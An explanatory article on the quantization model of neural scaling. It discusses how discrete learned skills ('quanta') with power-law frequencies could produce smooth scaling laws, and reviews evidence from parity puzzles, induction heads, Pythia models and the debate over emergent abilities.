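# Capabilities as many small mechanisms: the quantization model of neural scaling

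## What is the quantization model meant to explain?

The quantization model is a theory of how artificial neural networks gain abilities as they grow. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, each of which the network either has or has not learned. They called each piece a quantum (plural quanta), meaning an indivisible module of computation that, for example, retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm. The name alludes to Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks, but the theory does not otherwise resemble physics. It is also unrelated to the "quantization" by which engineers store a network's numbers at lower precision.

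Two observations that seem to conflict prompted the quantization model. When researchers average a network's performance over everything it does, they find that performance improves smoothly and predictably with network size. When they test one particular ability, they sometimes find it missing in a small network and present in a larger one, with little in between. The model offers a way for both observations to be true. It also implies that if a network's abilities consist of many small pieces, it is no longer obvious what people mean when they speak of its "reasoning" as one thing.

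### Loss, and how it falls

A language model is a neural network trained to assign a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or parts of words. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The largest models have billions or trillions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable across a large body of text, called the training data.

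Predicting the next word well takes a surprising range of abilities. Michaud and colleagues give the example of continuing the text "2534 + 7261 = ". A network could in principle memorise the answer, but for all but small numbers memorisation is so wasteful that learning to add is more practical. Predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists requires some knowledge of physics.

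Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network predicts. On a single token, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 8 bits for a probability of 1/256, and zero for a probability of 1. Researchers average this loss over millions of tokens to get one number for the whole network. Learning can never remove all of this loss, because no amount of knowledge determines what a person will write next. The part it could still remove is called the reducible loss.

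Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the average loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the depth or width of the network mattered little within a wide range. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law.

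In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed power, so multiplying the input by a given factor has the same proportional effect on the output anywhere on the curve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.076 for the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters then multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or about 0.95. A loss of 4.00 bits would fall to 3.79 after one doubling and to 3.60 after a second. The loss falls by the same five per cent whether a network grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion, although the second step adds a thousand times as many parameters. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would require a network about 9,000 times as large.

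This describes what happens without explaining why. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it "remains unclear" why cross-entropy should follow a power law at all.

The quantization model draws on a much older power law, Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. It describes how often words occur in a large body of text: a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common word turned up 60,000 times in a million, the second would turn up about 30,000 times, the tenth 6,000 times and the thousandth 60 times. The frequencies fall off gradually, leaving a long tail of words that are individually rare but together make up a good part of the text. Michaud and colleagues supposed that skills follow a similar pattern. In their model, each quantum has a use frequency, the fraction of prediction problems on which it helps.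 A few quanta help on almost every problem, while a long tail of others help only occasionally.

### Abilities that arrive suddenly

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a capability can appear suddenly during training. The paper studies Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. It covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed in their random starting point. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence: after the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8 again, the next token should be 9. In the training run that the paper plots in detail, the probability of the right answer stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. Some of the smaller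 models never learned to continue the sequence, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

Researchers call such abilities emergent. The word covers two easily confused comparisons, one between finished models of different sizes and one between earlier and later points in the training of a single model. Researchers disagree about how much of the abruptness comes from the networks and how much from the way people score them. Still, the Pythia result gives a concrete example of the puzzle, in which a model's average loss falls smoothly during training while a particular skill appears suddenly.

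### Induction heads

Researchers know a good deal about what switches on for one skill of this kind. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs by examining its internals. Researchers in this field use the word "mechanism" for a part of the network's internal computation that produces some of its behaviour, though they have not agreed on a formal definition. They usually call a mechanism a circuit when they can also follow how its parts interact, step by step.

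The standard example is the induction head. Most large language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described how two attention heads in different layers work together to continue a pattern that has occurred before. In a passage from a Harry Potter book, for example, the surname Dursley may have already appeared, divided into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", when the text reaches another "D".

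1. The first head has copied, into the position of every token, information about the token before it. The position of the earlier "urs" therefore carries a trace of "D".
2. The second head, the induction head proper, searches the context for a position with a trace of the current token. It finds the earlier "urs".
3. It copies what it has found and so raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

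The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues used this fact to define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more likely. The rule also has characteristic failures. In the same passage, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley", and when "Mrs Potter" first appears, a network with induction heads predicts it worse than it did before it had them.

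How these heads form matters for the quantization model. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference is a rough measure of in-context learning, their term for a model's ability to use earlier text. In every model with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats early in training (a nat is about 1.44 bits), rose to roughly 0.4 nats between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed at about that level. Induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change occurred in single-layer models, which cannot chain two heads together in this way.

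Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum offered a plausible reason for the suddenness in a 2022 post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Each of the two heads is of little use without the other, so early in training, improving either one hardly lowers the loss, and the gradient toward both is weak. Once both exist in rough form, improving one makes improvements in the other more valuable, and progress accelerates. The loss therefore plateaus, drops rapidly, and plateaus again, a pattern Nanda and Lieberum called a phase change. They presented their explanation as speculative, and two years later Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that relatively little was known about how these heads emerge.

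The switch to induction heads was unusual because it was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues remarked that many behaviours people find interesting, including arithmetic, would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Suppose a network acquires a skill that helps on one token in 10,000 and cuts the loss on those tokens from 8 bits to 1. A test of that skill will show a dramatic change, since the probability of the right answer rises from 1 in 256 to 1 in 2, but the average loss over all tokens will fall by only 0.0007 bits. If the network acquires a great many such skills at different times, the average loss will appear to decline smoothly. Michaud and colleagues proposed that smooth scaling laws average over many small, discrete jumps of this kind, and that larger networks do better because they have room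 for more of these skills, or quanta. To get a power law specifically, they added assumptions about the order in which networks learn quanta and how the frequency of use falls off along that order.

Jumps blur into a smooth curve only if they are small and happen at different times. A skill that helped on a large fraction of text would produce a visible kink, as induction heads did. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 small puzzles at once, some common in the training data and others rare. Each puzzle was to determine whether the number of ones among certain bits was odd or even. The loss on each puzzle dropped suddenly, at its own time, but the weighted average over all 64 fell far more gradually, in a transition more than twenty times as wide as that of the typical puzzle. The experiment shows that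 sudden drops can average out to a smooth curve, but it can't show that this happens in a language model, because the researchers had divided the task into separate skills themselves.

The idea that many simple parts can make up a capable whole is much older than language models. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the mind as a large collection of small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to count as intelligent by itself. He made no claim about learning curves. Nanda and Lieberum came much closer to the quantization model. In a section of their post titled "Speculation: Phase Changes are Everywhere", they conjectured that large models contain many circuits, that each may form in a phase change, and that the loss curve looks smooth because it is the sum of them all. They also suggested that scaling laws might follow from the statistical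 properties of all these circuits together. Part of their evidence came from a tiny transformer that they trained to add five-digit numbers. When they split its loss by the digits of the answer, they found a separate phase change for each digit.

Michaud and colleagues turned the conjecture into a mathematical model that other people could test. In the interview *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud said, "Who knows whether this is even the right model". He also pointed out that his method for finding quanta in a language model sorts every prediction into exactly one cluster, and so imposes some of the discreteness it is meant to detect.

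### Is there a mechanism for reasoning?

If the quantization model is at least approximately right, it bears on how people talk about AI capabilities. People say that a new system is better at reasoning or coding than the last one, and they treat each of these as a single ability. Both are broad capabilities, defined over a wide range of tasks. They are also what psychologists call constructs. We can't observe reasoning ability directly, so we infer it from answers to questions on a test meant to measure it.

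The habit often comes from a hope that interpretability researchers will one day find the mechanism in a network that does the reasoning, as they found the one that continues "D" with "urs". The discovery of induction heads encouraged this hope. In-context learning is a broad capability, since it covers every way earlier text helps predict later text, and Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most of it. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models without the usual feed-forward layers, but mainly correlations in large ones.

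The adding network suggests the opposite. Five-digit addition is a far narrower skill than reasoning, yet the small transformer learned each digit of the answer in a separate step. If addition splits into parts like this, then reasoning, which covers proofs, travel plans and detective stories, could well split into thousands of quanta, each with a tiny effect on the whole. Reasoning might also be less scattered than that, because a few quanta on which many others depend could matter much more than their number suggests. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quantization hypothesis typically treats skills as independent contributions that add up, and leaves largely unexplored how they build on one another.

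Whether a single mechanism produces most of what people call reasoning and whether the word "reasoning" names something real are separate questions. The first is about the inside of the network, and the second is partly about measurement. Doctors measure physical fitness and predict things from it, even though no single organ produces it and it depends on heart, lungs, muscle and more. Similarly, a network could have no reasoning mechanism and still have a level of reasoning ability that a test can estimate. Or the tests could be adding up various skills that have little in common besides the label. In that case, we could conclude from a higher score that a network has learned more of those skills, but not much about how it will do on the next problem.

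## How do discrete skills add up to a smooth scaling law?

Whether reasoning splits into thousands of small pieces depends partly on whether the quantization model is right. Michaud and colleagues stated the model's claims as three hypotheses, QH1 to QH3, each of which could be wrong on its own.

- QH1 (discreteness): many prediction problems break down into quanta that a network has either learned or not, and its loss depends on which ones it has.
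- QH2 (a common learning order): some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so we can rank them from most to least useful. This ranking is the quanta sequence. Well-trained networks learn the quanta in that order, and a larger network simply gets further down the list.
- QH3 (power-law frequencies): the use frequency of a quantum falls with its rank k in proportion to k^−(α+1), where α is some positive number.

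Having many skills to learn is not enough to produce a power law. Suppose a task has a finite number of equally helpful quanta and networks learn them in random order, contrary to QH2. A network that has learned a tenth of them will on average have removed a tenth of the reducible loss, so the loss falls linearly with the number of quanta learned. The loss also falls linearly if all the quanta are equally common, whatever the order. If each quantum is instead half as common as the one before, the remaining loss halves with every quantum learned, which is much faster than any power law.

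### From frequencies to loss

A sample is one prediction problem, such as one token to predict. Let pₖ be the use frequency of quantum k. If every sample uses exactly one quantum, these frequencies must add up to 1, so Michaud and colleagues divided k^−(α+1) by the sum of all such terms, a constant that mathematicians write as ζ(α+1):

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The loss then follows in four steps.

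1. Suppose that the loss on a sample is b before the network learns the quantum it needs and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum.
2. When the network has learned the first n quanta, its loss is a on the samples that need one of them and b on all the others. The average is Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).
3. Because the frequencies add up to 1, this equals a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …). Learning can never remove the first term. The second term is the reducible loss, which is the benefit of one quantum multiplied by the fraction of samples whose quantum is still missing.
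4. The area under the curve x^−(α+1) from n to infinity approximates the sum of the remaining terms k^−(α+1), and that area is n^−α / α. The reducible loss is therefore about (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α.

So frequencies that fall with exponent α+1 produce a loss that falls with exponent α. The exponent drops by one because the loss depends on the whole tail of missing quanta. The n quanta between rank n and rank 2n each have a frequency on the order of n^−(α+1), so together they contribute on the order of n^−α to the loss.

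With α = 1, for example, the first quantum helps on 61 per cent of samples, the second on 15 per cent and the third on 7 per cent. A network that has learned ten quanta still lacks the one it needs on 5.8 per cent of samples. A network that has learned twenty lacks it on 3.0 per cent, about half as many. Progress is slower when α is smaller. Halving the reducible loss takes about 5.7 times as many quanta at α = 0.4, the value in the main experiment by Michaud and colleagues, and about 4,200 times as many at α = 0.083, the value they inferred for a family of language models.

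The derivation assumes that each sample depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such samples monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on one gene, and call samples that depend on several quanta polygenic. If each quantum lowers the loss on polygenic samples by its own fixed number of bits, whatever else the network has learned, then the average loss is still a sum over quanta and falls in the same way. The loss is no longer such a sum when two quanta help only in combination, because the benefit of learning one then depends on having the other. The model excludes this case by treating quanta as independent, although Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a hierarchy in which some depend on others might make more sense.

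The assumption of equal benefits is easier to relax, up to a point. Before a network learns to predict a rare word from its context, it might guess the word at its overall frequency, so the loss starts higher for rarer quanta. If learning a quantum then multiplies the probability of the right answer by a fixed factor, every quantum brings the same benefit and the power law doesn't change. If learning it removes the loss completely, rarer quanta bring larger benefits, and the formula gains a term proportional to n^−α log n. Michaud and colleagues called this a small correction, which is true for very large n. But with α = 0.083 and 10,000 quanta learned, their formula implies that doubling the number of quanta multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.97 instead of 0.94, so estimating α from that part of the curve would give about half the true value.

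### Parameters, data and training steps

Developers control n only indirectly, through the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training, so the theory needs a further assumption about how the number of quanta learned depends on each of these.

For parameter scaling, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, so n is proportional to N and the reducible loss falls as N^−α.

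For data, they assumed that a network learns a quantum only if at least τ examples in the training set use it. A training set of D samples contains about D × pₖ examples of quantum k, so the last quantum the network learns is the one where this number equals τ. Its rank n is therefore proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). More data brings diminishing returns because each further quantum is rarer than the one before. At α = 0.4, a network needs about 2.6 times as much data to learn twice as many quanta.

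The data law applies when a network is trained on the same data many times. If it trains on each sample only once, the length of training may limit performance instead. For this case, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used, because a rarer skill contributes less to each parameter update. If the network learns all the quanta in parallel and the first takes T steps, quantum n takes T × n^(α+1) steps. The exponent for training steps is therefore α/(α+1), the same as for data.

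| What limits learning | Reducible loss falls as | Effect of doubling it, α = 0.4 | Effect of doubling it, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | N^−α | × 0.76 | × 0.94 |
| Training data (D) | D^(−α/(α+1)) | × 0.82 | × 0.95 |
| Training steps (S) | S^(−α/(α+1)) | × 0.82 | × 0.95 |

Each law holds only when the other two resources are plentiful. In the model, each resource separately limits the number of quanta. But as Michaud and colleagues noted, larger real networks also learn more efficiently, so developers can trade parameters against data.

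### Five hundred parity puzzles

To test whether neural networks can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues designed a task called multitask sparse parity. Every input is a string of ones and zeros, with control bits followed by task bits. Exactly one control bit is a 1, and its position determines which puzzle the network must solve. The task bits are random. Each puzzle has its own fixed set of positions among the task bits, and the answer is 0 if the number of ones in those positions is even and 1 if it is odd. The network isn't told which positions count for each puzzle.

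In a small example, control bit 2 is on and the second puzzle uses task bits 2 and 7. If the task bits are 01100010, bits 2 and 7 are both 1, so their sum is even and the answer is 0. Flipping bit 7 would change the answer to 1, while flipping bit 3 would make no difference.

The main experiment had 500 puzzles, each using three of 100 task bits. Michaud and colleagues set the puzzles' frequencies to follow a power law with α = 0.4, so that the most common made up about a third of all samples and the rarest about one in 17,000. They trained networks with a single hidden layer, varying its width from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million samples.

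On each puzzle, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. Different puzzles dropped at different points, the more common ones generally first, and the loss averaged over all 500 fell smoothly, close to a power law. The same pattern appeared whether the researchers varied the network's width, the amount of data or the length of training. The results for width were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting point influences which puzzles it learns.

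Michaud and colleagues reported that the measured exponents did not match the theory precisely, even on this task, which they had designed to fit it. For training steps at α = 0.4, the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.29, but they measured about 0.45. They attributed the difference to rare puzzles taking fewer steps to learn than expected. The time to learn a puzzle scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81, rather than the −1 in the theory. But putting −0.81 into the derivation gives an exponent of only about 0.35, which explains less than half of the gap. The limited number of puzzles may account for some of the rest. The formula assumes an endless tail of ever rarer quanta, but a network with only 500 puzzles to learn eventually runs out of them, which makes the loss fall faster near the end.

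The other two laws also had problems. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different values of α, the exponent for parameters came out below α when α was small and above it when α was large. They suggested that a network's size might affect how well it trains as well as how much it can hold. The exponent for data was well above the prediction at small α, probably because they stopped each run at its lowest average test loss, before the network had learned some of the puzzles it would have learned later. When they counted those puzzles too, the number learned grew with the data roughly as predicted.

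These discrepancies matter to anyone who wants to infer the distribution of skills from a loss curve. A researcher who measured an exponent of 0.45 for training steps and trusted the formula would conclude that α was about 0.8, twice the value that Michaud and colleagues used to generate the data.

### A learner that only memorises

Two years earlier, Hutter had derived the same exponent for data in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), using a much simpler learner, a lookup table. Each example consists of one feature, such as a word, and a label that is always the same for that feature. The learner recalls the label if it has seen the feature before and makes an error otherwise. One example is therefore enough to learn a feature, which corresponds to τ = 1 in the quantization model.

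After D examples, feature k contributes pₖ(1 − pₖ)^D to the expected error. This is the chance that the feature appears in the next example, multiplied by the chance that it appeared in none of the first D. Hutter showed that if the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α+1, the sum over all features falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Other frequency distributions give different learning curves. With ten equally common features, the error after D examples is 0.9^D, which is 35 per cent after 10 examples and about 0.5 per cent after 50. When the frequencies fall roughly as 1/k², as in one of Hutter's experiments, the error is still about 13 per cent after 50 examples and 6 per cent after 200, because some rare features always remain unseen. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that a single type of learner can produce an exponential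 curve or a power law, depending on the statistics of its environment.

Hutter also tried the lookup table on the first 20,469 words of a book. The learning curve fitted a power law reasonably well, though the error fell faster at larger amounts of data because the number of distinct words was finite. He conceded that the table was "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. It does not generalise from one feature to another, and it does not account for network size. Michaud and colleagues added laws for parameters and training steps. When their threshold is well above one example, chance has less effect on which quanta a network learns.

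However, a smooth power law in a language model's average loss is weak evidence about the model's internal mechanisms. The lookup table also has a power-law learning curve, even though it contains no circuits or algorithms apart from recall.

### Why the steps need not be sharp

Michaud and colleagues assumed that learning time depends on frequency without deriving it from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived this dependence for the parity puzzles in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They used a simplified model of the network whose equations they could solve exactly. The model already contains a function that solves each puzzle, and training only has to determine how strongly to use it.

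That strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, much as a signal in a network passes through two layers. As each number grows, it makes the other grow faster, like the two halves of an induction head in Nanda and Lieberum's explanation. The strength therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying low for a long time, then rising rapidly and levelling off. The speed of this process is proportional to the puzzle's frequency, as the law for training steps requires.

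From these equations, Nam and colleagues proved the three laws in the table above for their stand-in and gave explicit conditions for each. They added a fourth law for computation, which they defined as parameters multiplied by training time. When a fixed amount of computation is divided optimally between the two, the loss falls with exponent α/(α+2). At α = 0.4, doubling the computation therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. They also found that when α is small, a finite list of skills makes the loss fall faster than the simple power law. At α = 0.1, this happened even with a list of 50,000 skills.

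Their derivation shows that the exponent depends little on QH1. In the quantization model, the loss on one skill drops in a single step. In Hutter's model, the expected error on one feature falls exponentially as the data grows, and in the stand-in the loss follows an S-curve. All three give the exponent α/(α+1), because the skill at rank k follows the same curve as the first skill, stretched by a factor of k^(α+1). Any shared curve that falls fast enough would give the same exponent. The average loss could therefore follow the same law even if networks learned every skill gradually, so researchers have to look at individual skills to find out whether learning is discrete.

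Nam and colleagues then compared their stand-in with a real two-layer network on five puzzles. A real network has to discover how to solve each puzzle, so they first trained one on a single puzzle and adjusted the stand-in to match. The real network learned about 22 times more slowly, needed about 800 examples of the puzzle and used about four hidden neurons to solve it. The example and neuron counts correspond to τ and C in the quantization model. With these adjustments, the stand-in predicted roughly when each of the five puzzles would emerge as training time, data or width increased. In a transformer, too, the emergence times of five puzzles grew as k^(α+1).

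The match was looser when networks had few neurons. Some of these networks learned a rarer puzzle but not a more common one, so the learning order in QH2 was a strong tendency rather than a rule. The five puzzles also cover a much narrower range of frequencies than the 500 on which Michaud and colleagues found that rare skills took less time to learn than expected.

### What artificial data can establish

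The parity experiments show that the proposed mechanism is possible in a neural network, but not that it operates in language, because Michaud and colleagues built most of their assumptions into the data. They chose the power law of frequencies themselves. Each input belongs to exactly one puzzle, so every sample is monogenic. Parity also encourages abrupt learning, since a network that has found two of the three relevant bits can still do no better than guess. And solving a puzzle always brings the same benefit, because it reduces the loss on that puzzle from 1 bit, the loss of a coin flip, to nearly zero. The experiments did test whether ordinary training would learn the puzzles in order of frequency and how quickly the loss would fall, and the theory predicted the rate of that fall only roughly.

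*Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* studies data generated by an artificial grammar whose rules expand symbols into strings of other symbols. Some rules are much more common than others, following Zipf's law. When the task is to classify whole strings, the learning curve is a power law whose exponent depends on how steeply the rule frequencies fall off, much as in Hutter's model. But for next-token prediction, the task language models perform, the exponent depends only on the grammar's hierarchical structure, not on the rule frequencies. Real language has both a hierarchical structure and Zipf-like frequencies, so finding a power law in how often skills are useful would not by itself prove that this pattern causes the power law in the loss.

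## Do language models learn in discrete steps?

Ordinary text is a fairer test of QH1, the discreteness hypothesis, than the parity puzzles, because nobody has divided it into separate skills in advance. Since the average loss can't show whether learning is discrete, Michaud and colleagues examined how language models of different sizes predict individual tokens.

### Ten million tokens, seven models

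The researchers used seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings (the parameters that represent individual tokens). They measured each model's loss on about 10 million tokens from a held-out part of the training corpus. The average loss followed a power law across the six smaller models, with an estimated exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of this estimate because it did not fit the trend.

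In the Pythia models, token losses near zero were by far the most common, and a chart of the losses had no second peak. Larger models had more tokens with losses near zero, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits. If every token were monogenic and every quantum brought the same benefit, the chart would have two peaks, because each token's loss would take one of two values, a high one before the network learned the relevant quantum and a low one afterwards. Larger models would then have more tokens in the low-loss peak, as happens with the parity puzzles.

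This counts against only the simplest version of the quantization model. Some tokens are harder to predict than others, however much a network knows. The word after "once upon a" is nearly certain, while the first word of a new chapter could be almost anything. If each token had its own pair of values, the peaks would blur together even if every token switched abruptly.

The loss on one token across the seven models is more informative. Michaud and colleagues inspected many of these curves and found that on some tokens, the loss stayed high until the models reached a certain size, then dropped. More typically, the loss fell at several sizes.

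Even the abrupt curves are hard to interpret. Each has only seven points, and each model is on average about 2.6 times as large as the one before. An improvement that is gradual within one of these gaps looks like a jump. The researchers pointed out that a jump could also be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

### One quantum or many

If most tokens improve at several sizes, QH1 can be true only if most tokens are polygenic. To predict the last word of "she poured the tea into a", for example, a network might benefit from knowing that a noun is likely after "a", that people pour tea into containers, and that "cup" is the usual container. Suppose the loss starts at 9 bits and each of these three quanta removes 2 bits. If models acquire the quanta at different sizes, the loss will fall from 9 bits to 7, then 5, then 3 as size increases. If the same improvement came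 from thirty quanta worth a fifth of a bit each, nobody could distinguish the curve from a smooth one.

To produce a simple polygenic curve, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks. Each task combined its own parity puzzle with a puzzle shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 if both puzzles came out as 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has solved only the task's own puzzle can predict the answer with certainty when that puzzle comes out as 0, but can do no better than chance when it comes out as 1, so its average loss is half a bit. On the task the researchers highlighted, the loss dropped to about half a bit and stayed there until the network learned the shared puzzle, then fell to nearly zero.

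The polygenic reading predicts precisely where the curve should pause when there are two known quanta. But in natural text, nobody knows in advance how many quanta a token needs or how much each contributes, so any falling curve can be explained by assuming enough small steps. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their "riskiest" assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. In *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, a January 2026 essay, Michaud worried that polygenic tokens add epicycles to the theory, like the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to reconcile an Earth-centred system with what they observed.

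To answer this worry, researchers would need a way to identify quanta that doesn't depend on the loss curves the quanta are supposed to explain. Geneticists can similarly defend the claim that human height varies smoothly even though it depends on thousands of discrete genetic differences, because they can read a person's DNA without measuring the person's height.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

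Many of the best-known examples of emergence come from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rather than from the loss on single tokens. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score can produce the jumps in these examples. For example, exact-match scoring counts an answer only if every token is right.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is ten tokens long, and each model in a series has half the loss per token of the one before. For simplicity, assume every token is equally hard to predict.

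| Loss per token (bits) | Probability of each correct token | Probability that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 18% |
| 0.125 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.0625 | 96% | 65% |

The loss falls by the same proportion at every step, and nothing special happens to the network around the fourth model. Viewed alone, the last column makes the first three models seem unable to do the task and the ability seem to appear around the fourth, because it shows the probability of one correct token raised to the tenth power.

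Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. The jumps largely disappeared when they counted how many tokens of an answer were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer. They also chose a score strict enough to make image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

Their argument shows that a jump in exact-match accuracy is poor evidence for discrete learning. It doesn't explain why the loss on some tokens fell abruptly in the Pythia study, because cross-entropy loss on a single token has no threshold. A smooth curve under a score that gives partial credit isn't evidence against quanta either, if it averages over many different problems. According to Michaud and colleagues, a benchmark should improve gradually if the quanta it needs are spread widely along the quanta sequence, and abruptly if it depends on one quantum or several close together.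 Both sides therefore expect smooth averages but disagree about individual problems.

### Knowing the options before the answer

Defenders of emergence reply that a smooth early decline in loss on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that models are gradually learning to answer the questions. A network may first learn only that the answer has to be one of those listed. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 1 per cent, and a larger one gives each 25 per cent. The loss on the right letter falls from 6.6 bits to 2, although the larger model is no better at picking the right letter. A still larger model that gives the right letter 90 per cent has a loss of 0.15 bits. In this example, most of the improvement in loss comes before the models learn anything about which answer is right.

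This reply explains why the loss can improve before accuracy does, but not whether the later improvement is sudden. Researchers can test this by dividing the probability of the right letter by the combined probability of all four letters, which removes the effect of learning the format. If the result rises slowly from 25 to 90 per cent on individual questions, the model is learning the answers gradually. The reply is also weaker for arithmetic with open-ended answers. A network may first learn that some digit must come next, but that raises the probability of the right digit only to about 10 per cent. Further gains require some information about the sum.

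Learning the format can itself be sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

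When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero, below the 25 per cent that guessing would earn, because they did not answer in the required form. When the questions' share was above 20 per cent, all of the models scored around or above the guessing level. At a 10 per cent share, the models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 per cent or more. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored around or above the guessing level every time on the same 10 per cent mixture.

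The models therefore differed abruptly in a real skill, answering in the right format, and the scoring rule did not create the difference. Someone who saw only the rise from zero to 25 per cent might have mistaken it for a sudden gain by the larger model in the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

### The same network with another seed

Most scaling studies train only one network at each size, a weakness that the random replacements in this experiment address. If a token's loss falls sharply between two models, the drop might have appeared elsewhere, or not at all, with a different random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the network's starting parameters and the order of its examples.

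In his 2026 essay, Michaud checked this with several training runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Many apparent jumps did not recur under other seeds, where the same tokens showed only partial progress. If those tokens were monogenic, meaning that one quantum determined the loss on each, every run should have either the full improvement or none of it. Partial progress means that either the token depends on several quanta and different runs learned different ones, or the network can learn the relevant skill partially.

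Zhao and colleagues found a much clearer division on tasks built around one skill. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. To make the task easier for a transformer, they had the networks write their answers backwards and added markers showing which digits belonged together. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that succeeded on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

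To avoid the objection to exact-match scoring, the researchers also recorded the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over the problems. This score has no threshold, but the runs still formed two clusters. As the networks grew, the most common outcome changed abruptly from failure to success. The proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but it jumped between two layers and three.

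The difference between the most common outcome and the average matters when researchers have only one run per size. Suppose that a run scores either 5 or 90 per cent, and that the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. One researcher might observe 5, 5, 90 and 90, and conclude that the ability requires the third size. Another might observe 5, 90, 5 and 90. The average over many seeds would rise steadily through 22, 39, 56 and 73 per cent, even though no single run would score any of those values.

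Michaud and colleagues had proposed using several seeds to check whether the mean loss on a seemingly monogenic token decreases smoothly. The addition experiment shows that researchers also need to see how the individual runs are distributed, because the mean can be smooth even when every run either succeeds or fails.

A third experiment by Zhao and colleagues complicates the division into learned and unlearned. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training questions fit both the correct English rule, which depends on the grammatical structure of the sentence, and another rule, which depends on word order. On the test sentences, a network that followed the first rule would score 100 per cent and one that followed the second would score zero.

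With six layers, most of the 80 networks scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. With three layers, they formed a single group between these extremes, around 70 per cent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer networks that scored zero had also learned a rule, but a different one that worked equally well on the training questions.

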